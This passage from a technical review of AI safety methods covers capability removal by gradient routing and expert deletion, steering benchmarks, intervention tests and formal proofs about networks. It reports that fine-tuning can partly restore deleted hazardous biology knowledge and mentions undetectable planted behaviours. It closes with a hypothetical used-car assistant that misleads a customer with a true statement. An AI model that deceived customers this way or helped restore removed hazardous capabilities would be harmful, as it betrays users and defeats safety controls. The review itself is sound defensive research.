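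Text about virology always updates the virology module and never the other three. It also updates the shared core with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the main test, on a model with 800 million parameters. The core therefore learns from hazardous text by design, so whether switching off a capability removes it has to be measured. In a test on children's stories, a model with a topic switched off performed as well on that topic as an ordinarily trained model does 77 per cent of the way through training. When the topic was filtered out of the training data instead, the figure was 78 per cent. After fine-tuning on the removed topics, these figures rose to 86 and 87 per cent, while the figure for a model treated with a conventional unlearning method rose from 84 to 98 per cent.

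Matching the filtered model is a weaker result than it sounds, because the filtered model itself reaches 78 per cent. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from stories about other things. In the realistic domains, filtered models and GRAM fell further behind on removed subjects as size grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models learn more subject-specific material. The simulated attacker in these tests had only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more could partly recover the removed capability. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

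A simpler method did about as well in the main test. The researchers trained a core on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. This guarantees that labelled text on the sensitive subjects never updates the core. But the add-ons interfered with each other when several were active, whereas the GRAM modules did not. The simpler method also depended more on complete labels. When only half the data had labels, switching subjects off left the simpler method at 85 per cent on those subjects, the same as filtering, and GRAM at 60 per cent. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption, though they have not investigated it directly.

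### Modules trained on separate data

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model for organisations that want to contribute to training without sharing their data. Each organisation trains an expert on its own data, and the developers later combine the experts without joint training. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved performance by 41 per cent on average. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert without further training.

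If an owner's data have trained only that owner's expert, removing the expert also removes everything the model learned from those data. This guarantee is firmer than the one masking gives, because the other experts never trained alongside the removed one and so could not learn from it indirectly. But the model may keep the capability if it also learned it from other data. For example, after a hospital withdraws the expert it trained on case notes, the model may still answer medical questions using what it learned from public textbooks. Removing the expert is therefore enough for a hospital that wants its records out of the model, but not for a developer who wants to remove the model's knowledge of virology.

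### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require developers to plan the separation before the model learns the subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to impose the separation on mixture-of-experts models that have already learned the subject. In each layer, their method, REX, copies the eight experts whose use is highest on hazardous text relative to general text. During training, hazardous text updates only the copies and the router, while general text updates only the original experts and the router. Penalties push the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere. After training, the developers delete the copies and use a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

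The table shows results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% |
| Copies deleted, remainder cleaned | 32.4% |
| Cleaned model with the copies put back | 80.8% |
| Cleaned model fine-tuned with the copies in place, then deleted | 42.8% |
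| Cleaned model fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0% |

Putting the copies back restores almost the whole score, so they contain the knowledge. Yet deleting them removes only about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. The masks control which parameters training on hazardous text can change during this stage, but the original experts, the attention heads and other shared parts already held the knowledge. Most of the removal in this model came from the clean-up, a kind of method that fine-tuning tends to reverse.

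Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8 per cent, which they compare with 78.3 per cent for a model treated only with RMU and then fine-tuned in the same way. That comparison is relevant to a developer who does all the fine-tuning before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, and fine-tuning without them brings the score back to 63.0 per cent. The researchers fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with the life sciences removed. Someone trying to restore the knowledge would use biology texts and could well recover more of it.

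The cleaned model's score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Most of the loss was in biology and health, where useful and hazardous knowledge overlap. No deletion method can avoid this overlap entirely, because removing all knowledge useful to a bioweapons programme would also remove some medical knowledge.

### Deleting parameters that nobody has read

The developers needed labels for some of the data, a rule about which weights those data could update, and tests before and after deletion. They didn't have to work out what the deleted neurons, modules or experts computed.

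The checks don't require interpreting the parameters either. In a second model, Jin and colleagues deleted randomly chosen original experts instead of the copies, removing the same number in every layer. The score on hazardous biology fell only from 79.4 to 78.9 per cent, whereas deleting the copies lowered it to 64.3. This control shows that the copies affect the answers more than other experts do, but it doesn't show how the copies produce those answers.

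Gradient routing can make part of a network easier to read, although the part doesn't have to be readable to be deleted. Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", so a person can see roughly what it represents. The virology test used 640 neurons (80 in each of eight layers), and from their label a person can learn only which tokens the researchers routed there, not why deleting the neurons hurt the model's performance on general text so much or where the model kept the virology knowledge that remained.

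## Test whether reading a component lets you change the behaviour

Developers can remove a capability by deleting a module without understanding how the module works. Conversely, they can correctly read what a variable represents, change it, and find that the behaviour stays the same. Control requires that changing the variable also changes the behaviour in the intended way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat finding a component and intervening on it as separate stages in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of over 200 papers, and complain that earlier surveys often don't clearly distinguish the two.

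Suppose a network adds a safety warning to some of its answers. One of its units, $a$, is 1 if the question mentions a medicine and 0 if it doesn't. How much control $a$ gives depends on how the network calculates the warning score $y$.

The network might calculate $y$ from another unit that also detects medicines, without using $a$ at all. Then $a$ predicts the warnings perfectly, but setting it to 0 has no effect.

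Alternatively, $a$ might matter only in combination with a unit $b$, which is 1 if the question mentions a child:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

For a question about a child's medicine, the score is 1, and switching $a$ off removes the warning. The score stays at 0 for a question about an adult, whether $a$ is on or off. Someone who tested only questions about children would overestimate the effect of $a$.

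The network might also have a backup. Let $m$ be a second medicine detector, and let

$$y = a + \text{ReLU}(m - a).$$

Normally $a$ supplies the whole score and the second term is 0. If someone ablates $a$ by setting it to 0, the second term rises to 1 and the warning stays, which would wrongly suggest that $a$ had played no part.

### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layer that stores a fact is the best place to change it. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers.

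The researchers locate each fact by causal tracing. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the model again with the noise, but copy in the original MLP outputs from a few neighbouring layers at one token. If the probability recovers to 0.5, those outputs have restored 54 per cent of the lost probability, which suggests they carry much of the information about the fact.

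"Does Localization Inform Editing?" edits facts with ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. It measures success as the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. If causal tracing shows where to edit, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

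Edits achieved over 96 per cent of the possible increase on average in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the failures in the last layer. But the high success rate is also evidence against the assumption, because edits worked in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, including erasing facts and strengthening them. Tracing results were related to success in only one, which they had designed to resemble tracing by making the model recover the right answer from a noisy input. Even in that task, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

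The residual stream may explain this, because an edit in one layer can add enough support for the new answer to outweigh a fact stored in another layer. The old fact may then still be in the network, which matters if the edit was meant to remove it.

### Good detectors that steer badly

Steering changes an internal variable while the model runs, without changing the weights. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma models. It also tested how well most of the methods detected the same concepts in text.

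For each concept, the model answered ten everyday instructions in up to 128 tokens. A language model separately scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0. For example, to score well, a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge and asked for a recipe would have to write a fluent recipe that also mentioned the bridge. For each concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to score it.

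The detection column gives the chance that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes small additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
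| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. It detected concepts as well as the probe did, but steered more than twice as well. In the two autoencoder rows, choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse.

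Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a direction both to detect a concept and to produce text that contains it. A method trained only to produce the text scored only 0.026 for steering. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning both together may be the key to better steering.

Part of the autoencoders' low score comes from their labels. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the autoencoder's own features, which Wu and colleagues say often name particular words and miss broader ideas. A feature with the wrong label will fail the test even if it reliably steers the model towards something else. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select features and describe them again, autoencoders came close to LoRA's score. They also found that features chosen only for interpretability had a surprisingly strong effect on the behaviour their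 labels described. This substantially corrects the original result, although LoRA itself was well behind prompting in AxBench.

The way researchers apply a feature also matters. *AxBench* seemed to conflict with Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's demonstration of a model steered to keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* tried to reconcile the two, and reports that steering works best at about half the typical size of a layer's activations, within a narrow usable range. Holding a feature at a fixed value made the concept appear more often than adding a fixed amount did, without making the text less fluent. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested a commercial steering tool and found that keeping the text coherent was a major difficulty. With every method in *AxBench*, the model followed instructions less well as the steering got stronger.

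### How Steerling-8B amplifies and suppresses concepts

Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, computes its logits as sums of concept contributions and a remainder. It has a learned direction for every concept and generates text by filling in masked positions. To amplify a concept, the program adds its direction to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards.

The same amount of steering would affect some concepts more than others, so the program adjusts the strength. With a direction $\mathbf{e}_c$ of length 1 and the usual vocabulary vectors $W_y$, the strength is

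$$\gamma_c = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\, \mathbf{e}_c \cdot W_y},$$

where $\tau$ is the same for all concepts. If one unit of the direction directly raises the most affected logit by 0.5 for one concept and by 2 for another, a $\tau$ of 4 gives strengths of 8 and 2.

This makes the direct effects equal but doesn't predict how the logits will change. The program adds the direction before the concept module (the part of the network that calculates how strongly each concept is present), and the layers in between process it along with everything else, so finding out requires running the model.

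To suppress a concept, the program subtracts its direction from the hidden states and also lowers the logits of words associated with it. Simply subtracting the concept's contribution from the logits would raise those of words that point the other way. With a concept for academic and commercial publishing, this promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The program therefore applies ReLU to the contribution first:

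$$\ell_y \leftarrow \ell_y - s \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_c \cdot W_y).$$

Suppose the direction contributes 2.0 to "journal" and −1.5 to "problem". With $s = 1$, plain subtraction would lower "journal" by 2.0 but raise "problem" by 1.5. With ReLU, "journal" still falls by 2.0 and "problem" does not change.

### The results for Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues tested amplification on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on quality (fluency and coherence).

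| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly on average than prompting did, but the text was much worse than prompted text, though only about 12 per cent worse than unsteered text. Steering also failed completely for roughly a third of the concepts, where the model's own variable for the concept stayed near zero however strong the steering was. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model never having encountered an injected concept during pretraining. The intervention failed the validity condition in their own definition.

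A further stage of training then included four short periods of steering practice. In each, the program injected a concept at words that expressed it. The model learned to activate the matching variable and to give more probability to words typical of the concept.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of this practice from the effect of the additional training. Additional training without the practice raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208 but barely changed quality. Adding the practice raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 and the concept score only to 1.244, so the practice mainly helped the model write well while being steered. The model's scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

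The final model's harmonic mean of 1.148 almost equals the 1.156 for prompting, but the prompting score comes from the earlier version of the model. Both figures also combine averages over many texts, which can hide failures on individual texts. If one text scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scored the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though each text had failed. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the final model scored 0.963.

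If a model has been trained to respond to changes in a variable, a successful test shows that the developers have built a working control. It is weaker evidence that the model used the variable in the same way before that training.

### Whether built-in variables steer better

Madsen and colleagues argue that their architecture is better suited to steering because the model already uses the directions in its predictions, whereas other methods estimate a direction afterwards. The published scores, 1.148 for Steerling and 0.165 for the autoencoders in AxBench, can't show whether this is true because the tests used different models, concepts and prompts, and only AxBench required the model to follow an instruction.

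Comparing each method with prompting in its own test helps only a little. Steerling almost matched prompting, while ReFT-r1 reached 61 per cent of the prompting score on average and 91 per cent in the earlier layer of the smaller Gemma model. But the Gemma models had been instruction-trained and this version of Steerling had not, which probably made prompting a weaker baseline for Steerling.

Steerling also benefited from labelled concepts and training for steering, neither of which requires built-in variables. ReFT-r1 had both too, and it scored more than three times as high as the autoencoders even though it found its directions in finished models. Jørgensen and Hansen improved the autoencoders' results with labels alone. Supervision might therefore explain much of the architecture's apparent benefit.

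For a fair comparison, researchers would train two models on the same text, one with a concept module and one without. They would give both the same labels and the same amount of steering practice, learn directions in the ordinary model after training, and test both models with the same prompts and judge. They could also learn directions in Steerling after training and compare them with its built-in ones. Neither AxBench nor the Steerling tests make these comparisons. The comparison of the ParityTransformer's features with autoencoder features comes closer, but it covers only three tasks, and the two models were trained differently.

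### An intervention test

Before relying on a component for control, a reader should ask for a test along these lines:

1. Predict the size of the effect, and decide in advance how large an error is acceptable. Even where the equations already give the change in a logit, the prediction should be about behaviour. For instance, one might predict that halving the "medicine" variable will reduce the share of answers with a warning from 80 to 50 per cent, give or take 5 points.
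2. Keep the change within the range the model met in training, as the validity condition requires. If "medicine" was always between 0 and 0.9, for example, don't set it to 5. Values that are normal separately can also be unfamiliar together.
3. Make a change of the same size to another active variable. If that also removes the warnings, the effect may come from the disturbance and not from the variable's meaning.
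4. Measure side effects, including fluency, unrelated skills and other safety behaviour. Report how many individual cases failed as well as the averages.
5. Repeat the test on inputs chosen to make it fail, such as paraphrases, other languages, long conversations and cases where a backup might take over. Ideally, someone other than the developer chooses them.

Some experiments on other designs meet part of this standard. Researchers who blocked one-direction experts, or sent changes across a bridge to a dense network, predicted the direction of the effect but not its size.

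A component that passes all five steps influences the behaviour on the tested inputs by about the predicted amount. The behaviour may still occur on other inputs. Suppose suppressing a concept prevents harmful answers to all of 300 randomly chosen prompts. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, a test of 300 prompts would still show no failures about one time in twenty. A 1 per cent failure rate would produce about 10,000 harmful answers to a million similar prompts, and an attacker would look for the prompts most likely to succeed.

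Guide Labs has made broader claims than its benchmark supports. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) says users can add, remove and combine concepts without retraining. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concept steering as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs identifies and suppresses the concepts behind a harmful output, using instructions for explosive devices as an example. The scores for the 72 concepts measure amplification, so they don't show how reliably suppression prevents a harmful answer.

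The equations guarantee that the ReLU step lowers the logit of every word that the concept's direction promotes. But dangerous instructions can consist mostly of ordinary words such as "mix" and "heat", which a direction for explosives may barely promote.

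## Prove a bound on what the network will do

A test on 300 prompts can miss a failure that would occur on the next one. A proof can rule out that failure because it covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tested. Some proofs hold by construction, while others cover only one trained network.

### What a proof needs

A proof about a network needs a property stated in mathematical terms, a set of inputs, and an argument short enough to check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the template

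$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,\,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b,$$

where $t$ is an input drawn from the distribution $D$, $l$ is the right answer, $M(t)$ is the network's output, and $f$ scores that output. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the statement means that the network's accuracy is at least $b$.

The simplest way to prove a bound is to run the network on every input, as Lee and colleagues did when they checked their repaired programs on all 335,922 lists. This is infeasible for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. At the other extreme, anyone can prove that accuracy is at least zero without running the network. A useful proof takes less work than trying every input and still gives a bound high enough to matter.

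The method must also be sound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) considers programs that certify inputs for which small changes cannot change a network's answer. Such a program is sound if it never certifies an input wrongly, and vacuous if it certifies no input at all, so a vacuous program is also sound. Rounding can make a proof unsound, because computers round numbers that the mathematics treats as exact.

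### Outputs that can only rise

Some designs make certain proofs easy without making the network readable. In a monotone network, raising an input never lowers the output. Engineers can build one by replacing every weight with its absolute value, so that −0.3 becomes 0.3, and using an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU. Raising an input then never lowers any neuron's output, so it never lowers the network's output.

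Ordinary training does not guarantee a monotone network, even when the training data are perfectly monotone. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) notes that certifying that a trained network is monotone is not trivial. Developers can add a training penalty for breaking the rule, but *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the penalty usually applies only to the training examples, so the network may break the rule on unfamiliar inputs.

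If a network is monotone by design, running it on two inputs can bound its output for infinitely many others. Suppose a hospital network computes an alarm score that never falls as a patient's temperature or heart rate rises. It gives 0.75 for 39 degrees and 120 beats a minute, and 0.95 for 41 degrees and 160 beats. Every patient whose temperature and heart rate are both within those ranges must then score between 0.75 and 0.95. If the alarm sounds above 0.7, it will sound for all of them. We can prove this without knowing what the hidden neurons represent. But the design guarantees only the direction in which the score can move, so a network that gave every patient 0.75 would also satisfy it.

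The simple construction, with non-negative weights and ReLU, also can't represent an effect that levels off, because its output can only curve upwards (*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, 2025). *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* removes this limit by using weights that are all zero or negative, in at least four layers. Each layer reverses the direction of the effect, and an even number of reversals cancels out. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) instead combines maximum and minimum operations, and proves that the resulting networks can approximate any reasonably smooth monotone function. Neither solution helps much with text, because the words in a vocabulary have no natural order from low to high.

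### Outputs that can change only so much

A network is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network therefore never changes by more than its input does. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains how to build one. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is. ReLU has a constant of 1, and a matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Engineers can divide each matrix by its constant, which keeps every layer 1-Lipschitz whatever values training finds. A training penalty on stretching would only bring the constants close to 1.

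If we know $L$, a single run gives a distance within which the network's answer can't change:

$$r = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network scores a photograph of a road sign at 2.9 for "stop", 1.5 for "speed limit" and 0.4 for "give way". The top two scores differ by 1.4, so the certified radius is $1.4/\sqrt2$, or about 0.99. The $\sqrt2$ allows for the worst case, in which one change to the photograph lowers the top score and raises the second by equal amounts.

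The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, it consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker could change every number by about 0.018, or a single number by 0.99, and the network would still answer "stop".

An ordinary network might have a lead of 14, but if it has six layers that can each stretch a vector threefold, the product of the constants is 729 and the radius falls to 0.014. The true safe distance may be much larger, because the worst stretches in different layers need not line up. Finding that distance exactly can take impractically long. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

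The certificate guarantees that the network's answer will stay the same within the radius, not that the answer is correct. If the network mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign, it will make the same mistake throughout the radius. The radius can also be too small to be useful, so developers train these networks to score the right answer well above the others.

The method is hard to apply to language models. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the tokens' vectors together and becomes more sensitive as those vectors grow. Researchers have designed replacements, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. It is also unclear what distance to use for text, since adding "not" to a question changes only one word but can reverse the right answer.

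### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding a trained network makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The head in these networks gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to one that is smaller by 1, and copies whatever it attends to. In the list 7, 10, 12, 3, the 12 gets about 92 per cent of the attention. Gross and colleagues used this account to write 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much work they take and how high a bound they give. The table shows four of them.

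| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Run only simplified lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group similar numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group similar numbers, without combining related terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof with simplified lists works because attention takes a weighted average. If neither 7 nor 10 can make the network answer wrongly when it is the only number besides the largest and the last, a mixture of the two can't either. It is therefore enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

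Gross and colleagues also found that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last. This let them group similar numbers, treating many small ones as a single case. They then assumed the worst about anything their account left out, which they call pessimal ablation. Ablations in circuit research usually replace an unexplained part with its average value, but a proof requires the values that would harm the network's performance most.

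Combining related terms reduces that pessimism. Suppose one part of a score is 10 when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, and another part is the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives a bound of 0. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the largest number can add them first and prove a bound of 10. In the table, a similar trick doubles the bound with almost no extra computation.

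Understanding the networks therefore made the proofs shorter, but the shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. For a network that is right 99.92 per cent of the time, the proof guarantees only 70.2 per cent, because it counts every case it can't settle as a mistake. The bounds also provide a way to grade an explanation, because among proofs of the same length, they tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation.

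### Addition and shuffling

These networks had no MLP, the part of a transformer that is usually hardest to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that do have an MLP and that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as waves, but had confirmed what the MLP did only by trying every input.

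Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve. For a wave of frequency $k$ and a possible answer $c$, the area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Each neuron has its own value of $\phi$ and contributes one rectangle to the area. Standard mathematics limits how far a row of rectangles can be from the true area, given their widths and the steepness of the curve. Yip and colleagues could therefore bound the MLP's error from the weights, without running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They counted a bound as meaningful if the possible error was smaller than the typical output, which is a modest standard, and it applied to the MLP's output instead of the accuracy of the whole network.

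In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved bounds on the accuracy of networks that combine shuffles. Each network received two ways of shuffling five objects and had to name the single shuffle with the same overall effect. There are 120 such shuffles and therefore 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier teams had explained these networks differently, and Wu and colleagues could get no useful bound from either explanation alone. Using their own explanation, which partly unifies the two, they proved that 45 per cent of the networks were at least 95 per cent accurate. This took a third of the time needed to run every pair.

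Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, then calculates how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 4 in the idealised network and no real score differs from its idealised version by more than 1.5, the right answer still leads by at least 1 in the real network. If the scores could differ by 3, the program would have to count that case as a possible mistake. A wrong explanation can lower the bound but can't make it false. For the networks whose bounds were lower, it is therefore hard to tell whether the explanation was wrong or only too rough.

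### Why small errors block larger proofs

No explanation of a trained network is exact, and the parts it leaves out often look like noise. Suppose an explanation ignores 10,000 small effects, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 1. But if they all have the same sign, they add up to 100, and a proof has to allow for that unless it shows that this can't happen.

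Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. When they simplified three matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Multiplying the matrices together would have shown that the errors were small, but a short proof is meant to avoid that work. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up. They suggest settling for arguments about typical cases, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

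The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to produce proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with a single set of features. If layer $l$ has the Lipschitz constant $K_l$ and the description adds a new error $\delta_l$ there, the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

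If each layer adds an error of 0.1 and has a constant of 3, the bound is 0.4 after two layers and almost 3,000 after ten. With a constant of 1, the bound after ten layers is only 1. Designs that limit stretching could therefore help with this kind of proof, but ordinary attention has no finite constant to use in the formula.

In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from several features affecting the same neuron. A training penalty that pushed one feature to dominate each neuron made the description easier to use in a proof. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved about 60 per cent of the layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

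Sparse networks might be easier to prove things about, since errors can combine through fewer connections. But Gross, Yip, Wu and their colleagues all worked with ordinary dense networks, so the idea still needs testing. Most of the non-zero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined had no reliable description, so a proof would have to assume the worst about those weights or calculate their effects in full.

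### Many explanations for one network

The program of Wu and colleagues doesn't require its explanation to be the only one that fits, which matters because even a tiny network can have thousands. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations, in which every neuron stood for a logical operation such as AND or OR.

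They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched each step. One algorithm computes "either, but not both", and the other computes "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, they copied in activations from a run on another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

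When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Choosing the smallest circuit did not reliably leave a single explanation.

These results depend on what counts as an explanation. A circuit qualified if it gave the right outputs when run alone, on a task with only four basic inputs. The nonsense circuits that Drori found by pruning show how weak such a test can be. Stricter tests would exclude some of the 85 circuits, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out. Transformer Programs partly meet this requirement because nobody has to choose a circuit, although two readers could still summarise the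 same code differently.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A sound proof of accuracy is equally good whichever explanation helped produce it. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling one of 85 circuits needs to know that the other 84 can no longer produce it.

Retraining on the same task can also produce a different mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that all learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The proof strategies for networks that find the largest number did transfer to all 151 networks, but only because a program recalculated the bound for each one.

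### When the translation does the work

To say that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a translation between its activations and the algorithm's variables. They usually require the translation to be linear, so that each variable corresponds to certain directions in activation space. The general theory, called causal abstraction, allows any translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

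1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough translation can compute the input from them, run the algorithm itself, and produce activations that make the network give the required output. The match is then no evidence of how the network normally gets its answer.

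The proof shows that such a translation exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained translations. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched models with random weights almost perfectly on test examples, although those models could not do the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

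Restricting the search to linear translations therefore avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends causal abstraction and reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable stored non-linearly. It also cites small recurrent networks that do store variables non-linearly, which a linear search could miss.

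A design can avoid the problem wherever it fixes the translation before training. In a model whose logits are sums of named contributions, the value of "sports" is a specific number, so nobody can search for a more convenient way to read it, though its label may still be wrong. A narrow bottleneck, such as a single on-or-off code, could also break the theorem's assumption that no information is lost, but only if no information can bypass it. The theorem would then no longer guarantee false matches, but researchers would still have to show that a given match was true.

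Theory also shows that some planted behaviours cannot feasibly be detected, even by someone with full access to the weights.

### Stating that a model does not deceive

The template of Gross and colleagues works for any property that people can specify formally. They can specify "outputs the largest number" in one line, but "does not deceive" is much harder to specify, even for a single conversation.

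Suppose an assistant that sells used cars has read that a car's brakes are failing. When a customer asks whether the car is in good condition, the assistant tries to mislead them with a true statement, "It passed its inspection in March."

Requiring every statement to be true would let the reply pass but rule out honest mistakes. Forbidding the model to assert anything it represents as false would excuse honest mistakes, but the reply would still pass, and a proof would need a reliable way to read what the model represents. Sutter and colleagues show how easily a flexible enough method of reading representations can find whatever its user is looking for.

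A third attempt concerns the effect on the customer. For every claim $q$ that the model represents as false, one could require

$$P_{\text{customer}}(q \mid \text{reply}) \le P_{\text{customer}}(q),$$

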